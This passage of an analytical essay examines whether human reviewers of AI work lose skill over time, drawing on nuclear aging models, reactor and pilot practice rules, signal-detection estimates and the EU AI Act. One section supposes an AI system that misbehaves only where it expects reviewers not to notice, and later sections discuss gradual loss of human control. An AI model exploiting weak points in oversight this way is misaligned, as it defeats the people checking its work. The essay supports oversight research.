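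Two refreshers in quick succession would give an answer sooner. On the invented numbers, reviewers who have gone three years without a refresher miss 46 percent of errors. Under both models, the first refresher brings this down to about 24 percent. A week later, there is almost no recent loss for a second refresher to restore, so the miss rate stays at about 24 percent if refreshers restore only recent losses, but falls to about 16 percent if they can restore old ones too.

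To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate, the company would need about 330 seeded errors before the second refresher and another 330 after it. A team of twenty could split them, with about 17 per person in each test. The company would also need new cases for each test, and a comparison group that took both tests without the second refresher, in case people improved just from taking the first test. Planting that many errors would be expensive, but the experiment would take weeks instead of years.

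Gan and Gan propose a broader version of the same idea. An organization would test reviewers repeatedly on new cases, record how much practice and training each person had between tests, and estimate statistically how much skill reviewers retain between tests and how much practice and training each add. The scores should include false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

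### What the model could be used for

The most defensible use is ranking, as it was for Beckjord's reactor parts. If every missed error does equal harm, the added risk is the number of serious errors that reach a team multiplied by the rise in its miss rate. For three invented teams:

| Team | Serious errors a year | Rise in miss rate (percentage points) | Extra missed errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
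| Routine code review | 40 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Security review | 10 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Emergency takeover | 3 | 50 | 1.5 |

A manager who looked only at workload would train the code reviewers first, although they rank last on added risk. An equal error in every deskilling rate would not change this ranking, but the top two teams are so close that a small error in one team's rate could reverse their order. It therefore makes sense to train both teams before the code reviewers.

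A company can also use an aging model to set an expiry date for a safety argument. Suppose it justifies deploying an AI system partly by claiming that its reviewers miss no more than 25 percent of serious errors. With the invented numbers, that claim stops being true after 15 months without refreshers, or after about 22 months with a refresher at 12 months. Both aging models give the 22-month date because they don't diverge until the second refresher, so the company could set a first expiry date without knowing which model is right.

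Whether any schedule can keep the promise also depends on the model. If refreshers can restore old losses, a team with yearly refreshers averages 24 percent but climbs to nearly 30 percent just before each one, so it breaks the limit every year. Refreshers every nine months would keep it within the limit. If refreshers restore only recent losses, even continual ones would fail after a little over three years, and the company would need a better kind of refresher.

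The third use is estimating the cost of cutting training. Suppose each missed error costs $50,000, as in Srivastava and Sah's example. If refreshers can restore old losses, holding them every two years instead of every year eventually costs 1.4 errors, or $70,000, a year. If they restore only recent losses, the same cut costs about 0.4 errors, or $18,000 before rounding, a year. The second model has the worse long-run forecast but makes the cut look cheaper, because refreshers that leave old losses in place prevent fewer errors. Improving those refreshers would be worth far more than keeping them yearly, since raising ε from 0.6 to 0.9 would reduce missed errors in the sixth year from 4.0 to 2.2.

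A company can use such prices to apply Srivastava and Sah's budget rule, which divides spending between a better AI system and better oversight so that the last dollar spent on each prevents the same loss. A company that left out aging would misjudge the return on training, because that return includes preventing losses of skill that would otherwise build up. But if a better AI system halves the number of serious errors, it also halves the value of each refresher, so a company that followed the rule might let its reviewers' skills decline on purpose.

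### Rates per hour and constant review

An engineer might object that a failure rate per hour and a test interval suit standby equipment, such as an emergency valve, but not people who review all day and may miss one error and catch the next. Ten serious errors a year is also well above the IEC 61508 limit for low-demand equipment.

The review team example avoids most of this problem because it replaces the failure rate per hour with a probability of missing each error, which rises with effective age. It also omits the rule that a failure stays hidden for half the test interval. It keeps effective age and the two models of maintenance, which make up perhaps half of the nuclear method, and supporters should acknowledge that they have kept only that half.

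The discarded half still fits reviewers who stop reading but keep approving. Suppose one in ten reviewers lapses this way in a year, and only a seeded-error test reveals it. With yearly tests, a lapse goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the team does about 5 percent of its reviews without reading the work. Quarterly tests cut this to a little over 1 percent. For the settled team, that reduces the extra missed errors from about 0.4 to about 0.1 a year.

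Constant use also makes age harder to define. A valve wears a little each time it opens or closes, but a person can improve with use. A reviewer who works through each change unaided, and later learns which errors got past, may be better after a year. One who glances at an AI-written summary and clicks "approve" probably won't be. Effective age should therefore depend on how much real checking a reviewer has done lately, while attention needs a separate clock that counts hours or prompts. Gan and Gan advise organizations to record practice and diagnostic work instead of relying on job titles or attendance, and an aging model would be unusable without such records.

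## The case for a tested minimum of skill instead of a predicted decline

Nuclear regulators require reactor operators to practice a minimum amount, take yearly tests, and work under supervision before resuming their duties after an absence, so they don't need to know how fast an operator's skill fades. Supporters of a minimum skill level would treat people who check AI work in much the same way. An aging model requires a rate of decline, and a forecast of losses also requires the chance that the reviewers' automated tools will fail. Few employers know either number, but they can test which errors their reviewers catch today.

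### Practice rules for operators and pilots

The operator rules are in sections 55.53 and 55.59 of the NRC's regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*. To stay active at a power reactor, a licensed operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts (56 or 60 hours) every calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete at least 40 hours under another operator's direction before returning, including a full tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over a shift.

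Most shifts are quiet, so time on shift does little to prepare operators for an emergency. Section 55.59 therefore also requires them to practice events such as a loss of coolant, feedwater or electrical power every year, on a simulator where necessary, unless the NRC has approved a training program designed another way. They must pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years. If an operator fails, the NRC can require more training before the operator returns to duty.

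Airline pilots have a simpler rule. Under eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, a US airline may not use a pilot on a type of airplane unless the pilot has made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type in the past 90 days. Those made in an approved simulator count. A pilot who lapses must make three more while a check pilot watches, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a landing from an instrument approach at the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot then certifies that the pilot is proficient, and can ask for extra maneuvers first.

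Gan and Gan suggest that organizations could borrow the main elements of the reactor rules for people who check automated work:

| Element | Reactor operator | Airline pilot | Reviewer, as Gan and Gan suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | 56 or 60 hours a quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | A minimum volume of unaided checking |
| Regular test | Operating test every year | Covered by separate training and checking rules | Unaided test on cases with known answers |
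| Return after a lapse | 40 supervised hours | Three supervised takeoffs and landings | A supervised period |

Neither the operator rule nor the pilot rule states a rate at which skill fades. Both count things an inspector can verify, which makes them easy to enforce, but the wrong kind of practice can satisfy them. For example, the landing rule doesn't require pilots to fly by hand. The US aviation regulator encouraged more manual flying in 2013, but government auditors found three years later that the regulator couldn't determine how often pilots flew manually. A company that required fifty unaided reviews a month could have the same problem if most of them were trivial. Gan and Gan would base the minimum on the errors reviewers must be able to catch.

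### Putting a number on a reviewer's skill

Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their September 2026 paper uses signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology. In this theory, a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about every piece of work. Faulty work arouses more suspicion on average than sound work, but the two overlap, so the reviewer must pick a threshold and flag everything above it. With a lower threshold, the reviewer catches more errors but also flags more sound work.

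A hit rate, the share of errors that a reviewer catches, therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound work that the reviewer wrongly flags. The index d′ ("d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Fifty percent becomes 0 and 5 percent becomes −1.645. A reviewer who catches half of all errors and flags 5 percent of sound work therefore has a d′ of 1.645. A reviewer who flags work at random has a d′ of 0, even if the flags catch many errors.

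Suppose that with an automated checker's help the same reviewer catches 91.1 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate. Then d′ rises to 2.993. In the model, independent sources of evidence add up when d′ is squared, so the total splits into parts:

d′² = what an untrained person would notice + trained skill + the checker's contribution

8.96 = 0.25 + 2.46 + 6.25

If the checker fails, the reviewer is left with 0.25 + 2.46 = 2.71, whose square root is the original 1.645. From here on, "skill" means the middle term.

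### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Evidence has diminishing returns, so a more skilled reviewer will find few additional errors if a strong checker already exposes nearly all of them. The next table uses Gan and Gan's formulas to show what one more unit of skill would add for a reviewer with a skill of 2.46 and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Automated checker | Errors caught now | Errors caught with one more unit of skill | Gain (percentage points) |
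|---|---|---|---|
| None, or out of order | 50% | 61% | 11 |
| Weak | 72% | 79% | 6.7 |
| Strong | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |

An organization that pays for practice and training would stop paying for the extra unit long before the gain shrank to a tenth of a point. Gan and Gan simulated an organization that repeatedly decides how much to spend on practice and training, weighing the cost against the damage from missed errors. Its reviewers lose 15 percent of their skill every period, and the organization knows this. The checker is out of order 20 percent of the time, in outages that average about eight periods. Gan and Gan ran the simulation with three checkers and examined what happened when each failed after working for a long time.

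| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

When an interruption starts, the organization with the strong checker does barely better than if it had hired untrained people, who would catch about 12.6 percent of the errors. It then rebuilds its skill and nearly catches up with the other organizations within ten periods. A period has no set length in the model, so ten periods could be anything from an inconvenience to a disaster.

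The simulated organization pays for all the damage it causes and foresees that its reviewers will lose skill, but it lets this happen because that is cheaper on average. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8 percent of errors with the strong checker and 15.0 percent with the weak one. During interruptions, it misses 41.3 percent with the strong checker and 23.0 percent with the weak one. Because the strong checker still leads to fewer missed errors overall, a rule that kept reviewers skilled by denying them good tools would let more errors through.

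The percentages come from parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and different ones would produce a larger or smaller gap. The direction of the effect is more robust, but it depends on the checker substituting for human skill. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by pointing to odd passages that only a specialist can interpret. In Gan and Gan's formulas, the checker substitutes for skill whenever the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3 percent. At lower rates, a better checker still reduces investment in skill if the checker and untrained people together catch at least half the errors. The drop in doctors' unaided detection after AI was introduced in colonoscopy fits this account, but it could have other explanations.

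### How much skill to hold in reserve

Many organizations plan to retrain people if the automated checker fails. Gan and Gan point out that training takes time, and decisions made in the meantime depend on the skill people already have.

Suppose reviewers need a skill of 1, lose 10 percent of it each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the checker fails. They have to make the present decision and the next three without help. If they start at exactly 1, their skill is 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 at the later decisions, so they meet the requirement only once. To have a skill of 1 at the fourth decision, they must start with

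1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

People need a starting skill equal to the required skill divided by q^(L − 1), where q is the share of skill they keep each period and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect. They can start with less if manual checking during the interruption keeps them in practice.

Trainees already in training also lower the minimum skill the team needs at the start. If a class that adds 0.2 finishes one period after the checker fails, the team can start at 1.15. If the class finishes three periods after the failure, the team must start at 1.235, because it has to get through the third decision without the trainees.

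The rule requires a decay rate, which supporters of a floor had hoped to avoid. How much this matters depends on the delay. Suppose reviewers must always catch at least half of all errors, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The table shows the share of errors they must be able to catch at the moment the checker fails.

| Skill lost per period | If new training counts after two periods | If new training counts after four periods |
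|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52% | 55% |
| 10% | 53% | 60% |
| 20% | 57% | 73% |

Uncertainty about the decay rate moves the starting requirement by 18 percentage points when the delay is four periods, but by only 5 points when it is two. An employer that can't measure the decay rate could assume a pessimistic one and shorten the delay, perhaps by keeping a few half-trained substitutes or a contract with outside experts.

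The required score also has to allow for the time between tests, because a checker can fail the day before the next test, when the last result is oldest. If tests are four periods apart and nobody practices between them, the reserve in the first example has to cover seven periods of loss instead of three, and the required score rises from 1.372 to 2.09. This is a good reason to combine a test with a minimum amount of practice, as the reactor rules do.

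### A floor or the lowest expected loss

Someone who minimizes expected loss weights the damage from each event by its probability. If the checker becomes half as likely to fail, the damage from a failure gets half the weight, which justifies keeping less reviewer skill. A tested minimum requires reviewers to catch a fixed share of errors whenever the checker fails, even if that happens once in twenty years.

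Gan and Gan calculated the cost of a minimum detection rate of 50 percent for the same three checkers. The cost is in the model's own units and includes both maintenance and the damage from missed errors.

| Checker | Cost per period without a floor | Extra cost of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.835 | 0 |
| Medium | 1.203 | 0 |
| Strong | 0.701 | 0.106 |

With the weak and medium checkers, the organization already keeps enough skill to meet the floor without being required to. With the strong checker, the floor raises the cost by about 15 percent, to 0.807. That is still about a third below the cost with the medium checker, so the savings from switching to the strong checker more than cover the floor.

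An economist would object that the extra 0.106 is a net loss, because it is what remains after subtracting the damage that the added skill prevents. By construction, the organization without a floor minimizes the total of spending and damage, so any further spending on skill exceeds the damage it prevents. If the inputs are right, leaving out the floor can't be a mistake.

The calculation's main weakness is that it needs the probability of an interruption, which is hard to estimate when an organization's checker has failed only twice in ten years. Knowing the average share of downtime isn't enough either, because the value of skill also depends on how the interruptions are spread over time. With the medium checker out of order 20 percent of the time, a first unit of skill is worth 2.46 if the interruptions are scattered at random. If they come in long stretches, it is worth 1.98 while the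 checker works and 4.38 once it has failed.

The calculation also assumes that errors arrive at a steady rate. If a software change both disables the checker and introduces new bugs, errors arrive when reviewers are least able to catch them, and the reserve it calculates as optimal is too small. A floor's guarantee applies to each error of the kind it covers, regardless of when the error arrives.

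Organizations that don't pay for all the damage they cause are a separate problem. With the medium checker, an organization that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57, compared with 2.46 for one that bears all of it. It catches 23 percent of errors when the checker fails, compared with 50 percent. The floor would also cost it 0.190 per period with the strong checker, more than it would cost a fully accountable organization. The companies with the most to gain from cutting training would therefore have the strongest reason to oppose a floor, which is a reason for someone outside the company to set it.

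Someone also has to choose the floor, and nothing in the model justifies 50 percent in particular. A floor of 90 percent would require a skill of 8.31, about 3.4 times that of the organization with the medium checker. Choosing between the two means weighing the damage from missed errors against the cost of training, so a regulator can't set a sensible floor without considering expected loss.

### Accepting more false alarms

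During an interruption, reviewers can make up for some missing skill by becoming more suspicious. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent has a large effect in Gan and Gan's example:

| Quantity | At 5% false alarms | At 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught when the medium checker first fails | 50.0% | 78.9% |
| Errors caught when the strong checker first fails | 21.5% | 50.6% |
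| Skill needed to catch 90% of errors | 8.31 | 4.26 |

The organization with the strong checker would then only just meet a 50 percent floor without extra training, but its reviewers would hold up 200 changes in a batch of 1,000 sound ones, instead of 50. Someone would have to reexamine those changes or let them wait. A software team could probably tolerate that delay for a week, but an emergency room could not.

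At the extreme, an organization could hold back all work until the checker is available again. If it can safely suspend a service, or has another independent checker, it may need little or no human skill in reserve. A sensible minimum would therefore apply to the whole fallback arrangement and require human skill only where work must continue and people are the only protection left.

### Testing the floor

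To test whether reviewers meet a minimum skill level, an organization first lists the errors they must catch and the information they would still have if the checker failed. It then gives the reviewers new cases for which independent experts have established the answers, once with the checker and once without. Real errors are often too rare to fill a test, so the organization can add seeded errors. The cases should resemble those reviewers would face during an interruption. If the checker is likely to fail on unfamiliar work, a test of familiar work will overstate the reviewers' skill.

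With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the medium-checker team's d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. Most of that uncertainty comes from the sound cases, because false alarms are so rare that a few more or fewer change d′ considerably. For example, seven false alarms instead of three would lower d′ by 0.4. Increasing the sound cases to 400 cuts the standard error to 0.16.

A company has to allow for this noise when it sets the pass mark. Suppose the floor is 50 percent detection at 5 percent false alarms, and the company wants at most a 5 percent chance of passing a team that is exactly at the floor. With 100 cases of each kind, the team would need to score the equivalent of about 66 percent detection. Raising the number of sound cases to 400 would lower this to about 61 percent. The company would then add the reserve for later losses.

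Measuring decline is much harder. The standard error of d′² is about 0.8, but the medium-checker team would lose only 0.37 in one period without practice or training. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that loss, using a statistical test with the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate, the company would need roughly 7,000 faulty and 7,000 sound cases before the period and as many again after it. If it waited four periods, the loss would grow to about 1.2, and around 600 of each would be enough. The best practical argument for a floor is that the same test, though useless for tracking decline from one period to the next, can easily show that the team's d′² of 2.71 is far short of the 8.56 it needs for 90 percent detection.

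Gan and Gan estimate the decay rate from repeated tests, where the same noise makes skill seem to fade faster than it does. To correct for this, they split each test in half and use one half to adjust for the noise in the other.

The tests can also reveal problems other than lost skill. Suppose the medium checker, scored alone, has a d′² of 6.25. Reviewers who combine its evidence fully with their own should reach 8.96 and catch 91.1 percent of errors. If they reach only 6.25 and catch 80 percent, they may be following the checker, which would be automation bias. Other possible explanations are that they notice the same things as the checker, or that it gives them too little information because it reports only "pass" or "fail". Repeating the checker's own test on recent work can show that it has become worse, which matters because people call on the human reserve only after they know the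 checker has failed.

A test with seeded errors covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. An average score can also hide reviewers' weakness at catching one kind. If reviewers catch 80 percent of 90 coding slips and 10 percent of 10 dangerous design flaws, they catch 73 of the 100 errors and pass comfortably. The company would need a separate minimum score for design flaws and enough flaws to test it, so each kind of error on the list adds more cases. At ten minutes a case, even the basic test of 200 cases takes one person about 33 hours.

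People also try harder in an examination. A reviewer who has stopped reading on ordinary days may read carefully during the test and pass it, so the result shows the reviewer's ability but not their usual effort. Planting errors in everyday work without warning would measure both together. The index also doesn't measure speed, which matters because a reviewer needs to find a flaw before the change goes live.

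Gan and Gan propose testing whether a tool causes skill to decline by introducing it to different teams in random order and testing everyone without it at intervals. A second random draw would decide which teams get extra training. If unaided skill stayed level despite less practice, or if a little training was enough to preserve it, teams could meet a minimum skill requirement with almost no extra effort.

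### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is closer to setting a minimum of skill than to predicting a decline, but it doesn't require a test of that skill. The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design, and requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. For some biometric systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

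The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. It sets no minimum amount of practice, no retest and no procedure for someone who has lost the skill, and it leaves organizations free to arrange their own resources. A company could check a reviewer's competence in the first year and never check again. An inspector might reasonably object that "necessary competence" has to last, but would have no numerical standard to apply.

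*The oversight paradox*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, similarly criticizes the Act for largely assuming a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability. It argues that employers should have to provide regular practice without the AI system, but doesn't propose a level of performance or a way to measure it.

Technical standards may fill part of the gap. In August 2026 the German standards body DIN published a draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its headings include testing for automation bias, reviewing oversight assignments, and the competency of people who check biometric identifications, but none mentions maintaining unaided skill. DIN gave October 7 as the deadline for public comments.

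Neither article applies yet. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The same law weakened a broader duty that already applied. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

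Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private company could therefore keep an old system unchanged for years while its reviewers forgot how to do the work themselves, and their loss of skill alone would never bring the system under Articles 14 and 26.

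## The case that oversight does not behave like a component

An aging model and a skill floor both treat a reviewer somewhat like a machine part whose condition an employer can measure and restore. Several safety researchers have made arguments that count against this, though none was writing about aging models of AI oversight, so applying their arguments here takes some interpretation. Most of the arguments only limit what such a model can do. But the model fails when an AI system's errors tend to occur where checking is weakest, when harm builds up without a triggering event, and when reviewers couldn't judge the work even at their best.

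### Falling behind without losing skill

Reviewers of AI work can fall behind even if their skill stays the same, because they may have twice as much to review next year, with errors that are harder to see. A valve, by contrast, has to withstand about the same pressure in its thirtieth year as in its first.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, models the amount of work. People can review everything properly only if

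V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each item needs, and C is the time available. Naito is concerned with institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices and scientific journals. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting.

Suppose an office has 50 percent more reviewer time than it needs, and its workload grows by 30 percent a year. Without new staff, it runs out of reviewer time after about a year and a half. Doubling the staff delays this by only 2.6 years. Once that happens, reviewers skip some items or give each one less attention. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid. But Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated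 hypothesis, and it applies less well to a company that reviews its own AI agent's code, because the company can slow the agent down.

The errors can also become harder to find. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had AI models check other models' answers to more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The same checker caught a much smaller share of the wrong answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. The checkers were AI models that are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people. But the experiment shows that a checker's miss rate can rise when only the work being checked has changed.

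Engineers already have models in which both load and capacity can change. In the study of the corroding pipe at Surry, the pipe burst when the load exceeded the capacity. For reviewers, the load would be the amount and difficulty of the work, and the capacity would be their time and skill. To distinguish harder work from lost skill, an employer could test reviewers every year on new cases from both an old AI system and the current one. If they still miss 20 percent of the old system's errors but miss 35 percent of the current one's, the work has become harder. If they miss 35 percent of both, they have probably lost skill, and a refresher might help.

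Most measurements of this kind are single results. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.13. An employer would have to repeat such a test with each new model to see a trend.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list other data that a load-capacity model would need. They distinguish how much oversight AI research requires, how much an organization could provide, and how much it actually provides, since a company may have capable reviewers and not use them. Two of their proposed measures are the time researchers spend on oversight and the share of AI-written work that is defective, sorted by how closely people checked it. If defects become more common at the same level of checking, the need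 for oversight has probably grown. They rate the defect measure as the most laborious of those they recommend for tracking oversight. They also expect some changes to help reviewers, such as detailed logs of what AI systems do and better monitoring tools, so load won't necessarily outgrow capacity.

An aging model can therefore accommodate a changing task, but its forecasts will cover a shorter period. A corroding pipe loses metal gradually, while review can suddenly become much harder when a company switches to a new AI model. A forecast of the miss rate should expire no later than the day of the switch.

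### Errors that concentrate where checking is weak

A cooling pipe is no more likely to break when the emergency valve is jammed, so analysts can use the valve's average unavailability as the chance that it will fail when needed. An AI system's errors may be less independent of the people who check them.

This can happen without the system intending it. Developers tend to fix the kinds of error that reviewers report, which leaves the kinds that reviewers miss. In the invented example below, reviewers always miss 10 percent of obvious errors and 80 percent of subtle ones.

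| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors missed | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the developers' fixes | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45% |
| After the developers' fixes | 10 | 50 | 41 | 68% |

The AI system has improved, the reviewers are as good as before, and slightly fewer errors get through. But an analyst who fitted an aging curve to the overall miss rate would conclude that the reviewers had badly declined. Calculating a separate miss rate for each kind of error would prevent this mistake.

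A system that worked against its overseers would be a harder problem. If it misbehaved only where it expected nobody to notice, the reviewers' record on ordinary mistakes would be a poor guide to their chance of stopping it. Chan and colleagues propose that companies count attempts by AI systems to subvert their research, and test whether their oversight would catch a system told to try. The results would be useful, but a system following instructions may not behave like one acting on its own.

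Supporters of a skill floor have a partial answer, since a floor must hold whenever an error arrives. Allowing for the worst timing requires only a small adjustment. The hypothetical review team with yearly refreshers would have to plan for a miss rate of about 30 percent instead of its average of 24 percent.

Allowing for the kind of error weakens the guarantee much more. In the table, reviewers miss 45 percent of errors at first, but if every error could be a subtle one, the company can only count on them to miss no more than 80 percent. When errors follow the weak points in checking, the expected number of losses per year, which is the aging model's main output, has little meaning. A floor still offers a guarantee, but only for the kinds of error that somebody has listed and tested.

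### How quiet years lead to less checking

A valve wears whether or not anyone wants it to, but Rasmussen (1997) argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that organizations wear down their own safeguards through ordinary, sensible work.

He described workers as moving within a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the company goes broke, beyond another the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to stay away from the financial boundary, and workers look for easier methods to stay away from the workload boundary. Both pressures move the organization toward the safety boundary. People keep finding shortcuts because conditions vary from day to day and they have to improvise anyway.

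Several layers of protection can make this worse. When someone breaches one layer, the others still hold, so nothing visible happens and nobody learns of the breach. Rasmussen concluded that under cost pressure such defenses are likely to "degenerate systematically through time". His example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies overloaded their vehicles, the ferry carried too many passengers, and its crew worked under time pressure. Each group was saving money or effort in its own area, and none could see the whole situation. In Rasmussen's view, if the final mistake hadn't caused the accident, another would have.

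A company that reviews AI work could drift in the same way, because a year without losses looks like evidence that it needs less checking. Suppose one bad change a year reaches the reviewers, who at first miss 10 percent of such changes. After every year without a loss, managers cut review time, and the miss rate rises by 5 percentage points. After a loss, they restore the original level of checking. The second row of the table shows what happens if the company then buys a safer AI system that makes half as many bad changes.

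| AI system | Bad changes reaching reviewers per year | Years between losses if checking stays constant | Years between losses if quiet years reduce checking | Average miss rate if quiet years reduce checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 10 | 4.5 | 22% |
| Safer | 0.5 | 20 | 6.8 | 30% |

The safer system should halve the losses, but it reduces them by only a third, because longer quiet periods give managers more time to cut back. Rasmussen likewise reported from his own research that people often adapted to safety improvements in ways that canceled some of the benefit.

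A calendar-based aging curve would miss this, because the decline depends on how long the company has been lucky. But the feedback is easy to simulate. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a system dynamics model of his account that reproduces the drift toward the safety boundary. An analyst could take each year's miss rate from such a simulation and enter it in the event tree, as in the method of Mohaghegh and colleagues. For the original AI system in the table, the average miss rate would be 22 percent instead of 10.

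It is hard to find the right rule for how managers respond. The 5-point rise is invented, and a simulation built on Rasmussen's account can show that the account is coherent, but not how fast any real company drifts. The simulation is more useful for comparing remedies. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns worked only as long as someone kept up the pressure, and preferred to make the boundary visible so that people could learn to work near it. Seeded errors could do this for AI review by showing managers the miss rate even in a year without losses. Managers would then have evidence other than the lack of losses when they set the review budget.

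### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that accidents come from inadequate control over how the parts of a system interact, and that a chain of component failures is often a poor description of what happened.

One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers were told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and left the controls alone. But a catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. Although every component worked as specified, the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

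AI review could fail in a similar way. One AI agent might propose deleting old customer records because a backup holds copies, while another proposes keeping backups for only thirty days. A reviewer approves both changes because each is reasonable on its own. A month later the records are gone, yet neither approval would count as a miss in the reviewer's miss rate. Leveson makes the same point about valves. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability in isolation, but its safety depends on the rest of the plant.

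In 2004 Leveson wrote that extending probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to software, management and complex human work "leads to a dead end". In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she still defines risk by how well controls keep a system within safe limits, not by the probability of failures. She also expects AI to make work harder for people who monitor industrial processes.

However, her position leaves more room for an aging model than the "dead end" remark suggests. In the 2026 paper she says that her approach extends the older view of accidents rather than replacing it, since components still fail. In 2004 she described the way organizations adapt as "not a random process" and therefore potentially predictable. She and her colleagues also used system dynamics to study how safety controls had weakened before bacteria contaminated the water supply of Walkerton, Canada.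 She mainly objects to using failure probabilities to sum up the risk.

An analyst could add a branch to the event tree for approved changes that conflict with each other, but only after somebody has thought of the possibility. An aging model therefore covers the errors that a reviewer could have caught in the work under review, and the company should expect some losses beyond its forecast.

Leveson also recommends watching whether the assumptions behind a safety analysis still hold. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Earlier research had shown that the catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that operators used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the tests. Relying on a reviewer's test score, for instance, means assuming that the AI model, tools and workload have not changed since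 the test. A company can check all three every month without knowing anyone's rate of decline.

### Harm without a triggering event

An event tree starts with an initiating event, but in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a kind of harm that may not have one. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI gradually takes over their roles. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose business to those that don't. This loss of influence could happen without a sudden takeover or any AI system scheming against people, and even if each system did exactly what its users asked.

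A bank might let an AI system approve loans of up to $1,000, then $10,000, then any amount. Every step is legal and follows a successful trial. Ten years later, nobody at the bank can explain its lending policy or knows how to change it. No triggering event occurred, so the event frequency is zero and the event tree gives a risk of zero, however weak the human barrier has become.

An analyst could pick an event, such as the bank's last expansion of the system's authority. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly diagrams gradual loss of control as a path from hazard to harm, with the displacement of human workers as the event, though it acknowledges that this risk has no single defining event. The diagram may help people discuss the problem. But displacement on that scale would happen once, over many years, so nobody can estimate its frequency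 from past cases as they can for broken pipes. Leveson considers the choice of a starting event arbitrary even for ordinary accidents.

Whether societies would drift this far is disputed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and expects social conflict and organized resistance to slow or reverse the drift. This criticism of the forecast seems fair, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and argue that economic pressure would weaken it. But even a slow or reversible loss of influence would not fit into an event tree.

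A defender of modeling could track oversight as a separate quantity. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses a more abstract measure, the ratio of oversight capability to AI capability. In one of its examples, AI progress stays below the point of runaway growth because a growing share of research effort goes to oversight. The next table shows the results of the example's equations when both capabilities start at 1.

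| AI capability | Share of effort spent on oversight | Oversight capability | Oversight relative to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 90% | 13 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 140 | 0.014 |

Oversight falls far behind even when it gets nearly all the effort, because the example assumes that each advance in oversight makes the next one much harder. If the difficulty grew more slowly, oversight could keep up. The paper recommends measuring how quickly oversight research becomes harder. It also states that using the ratio to judge whether oversight is adequate is a modeling assumption.

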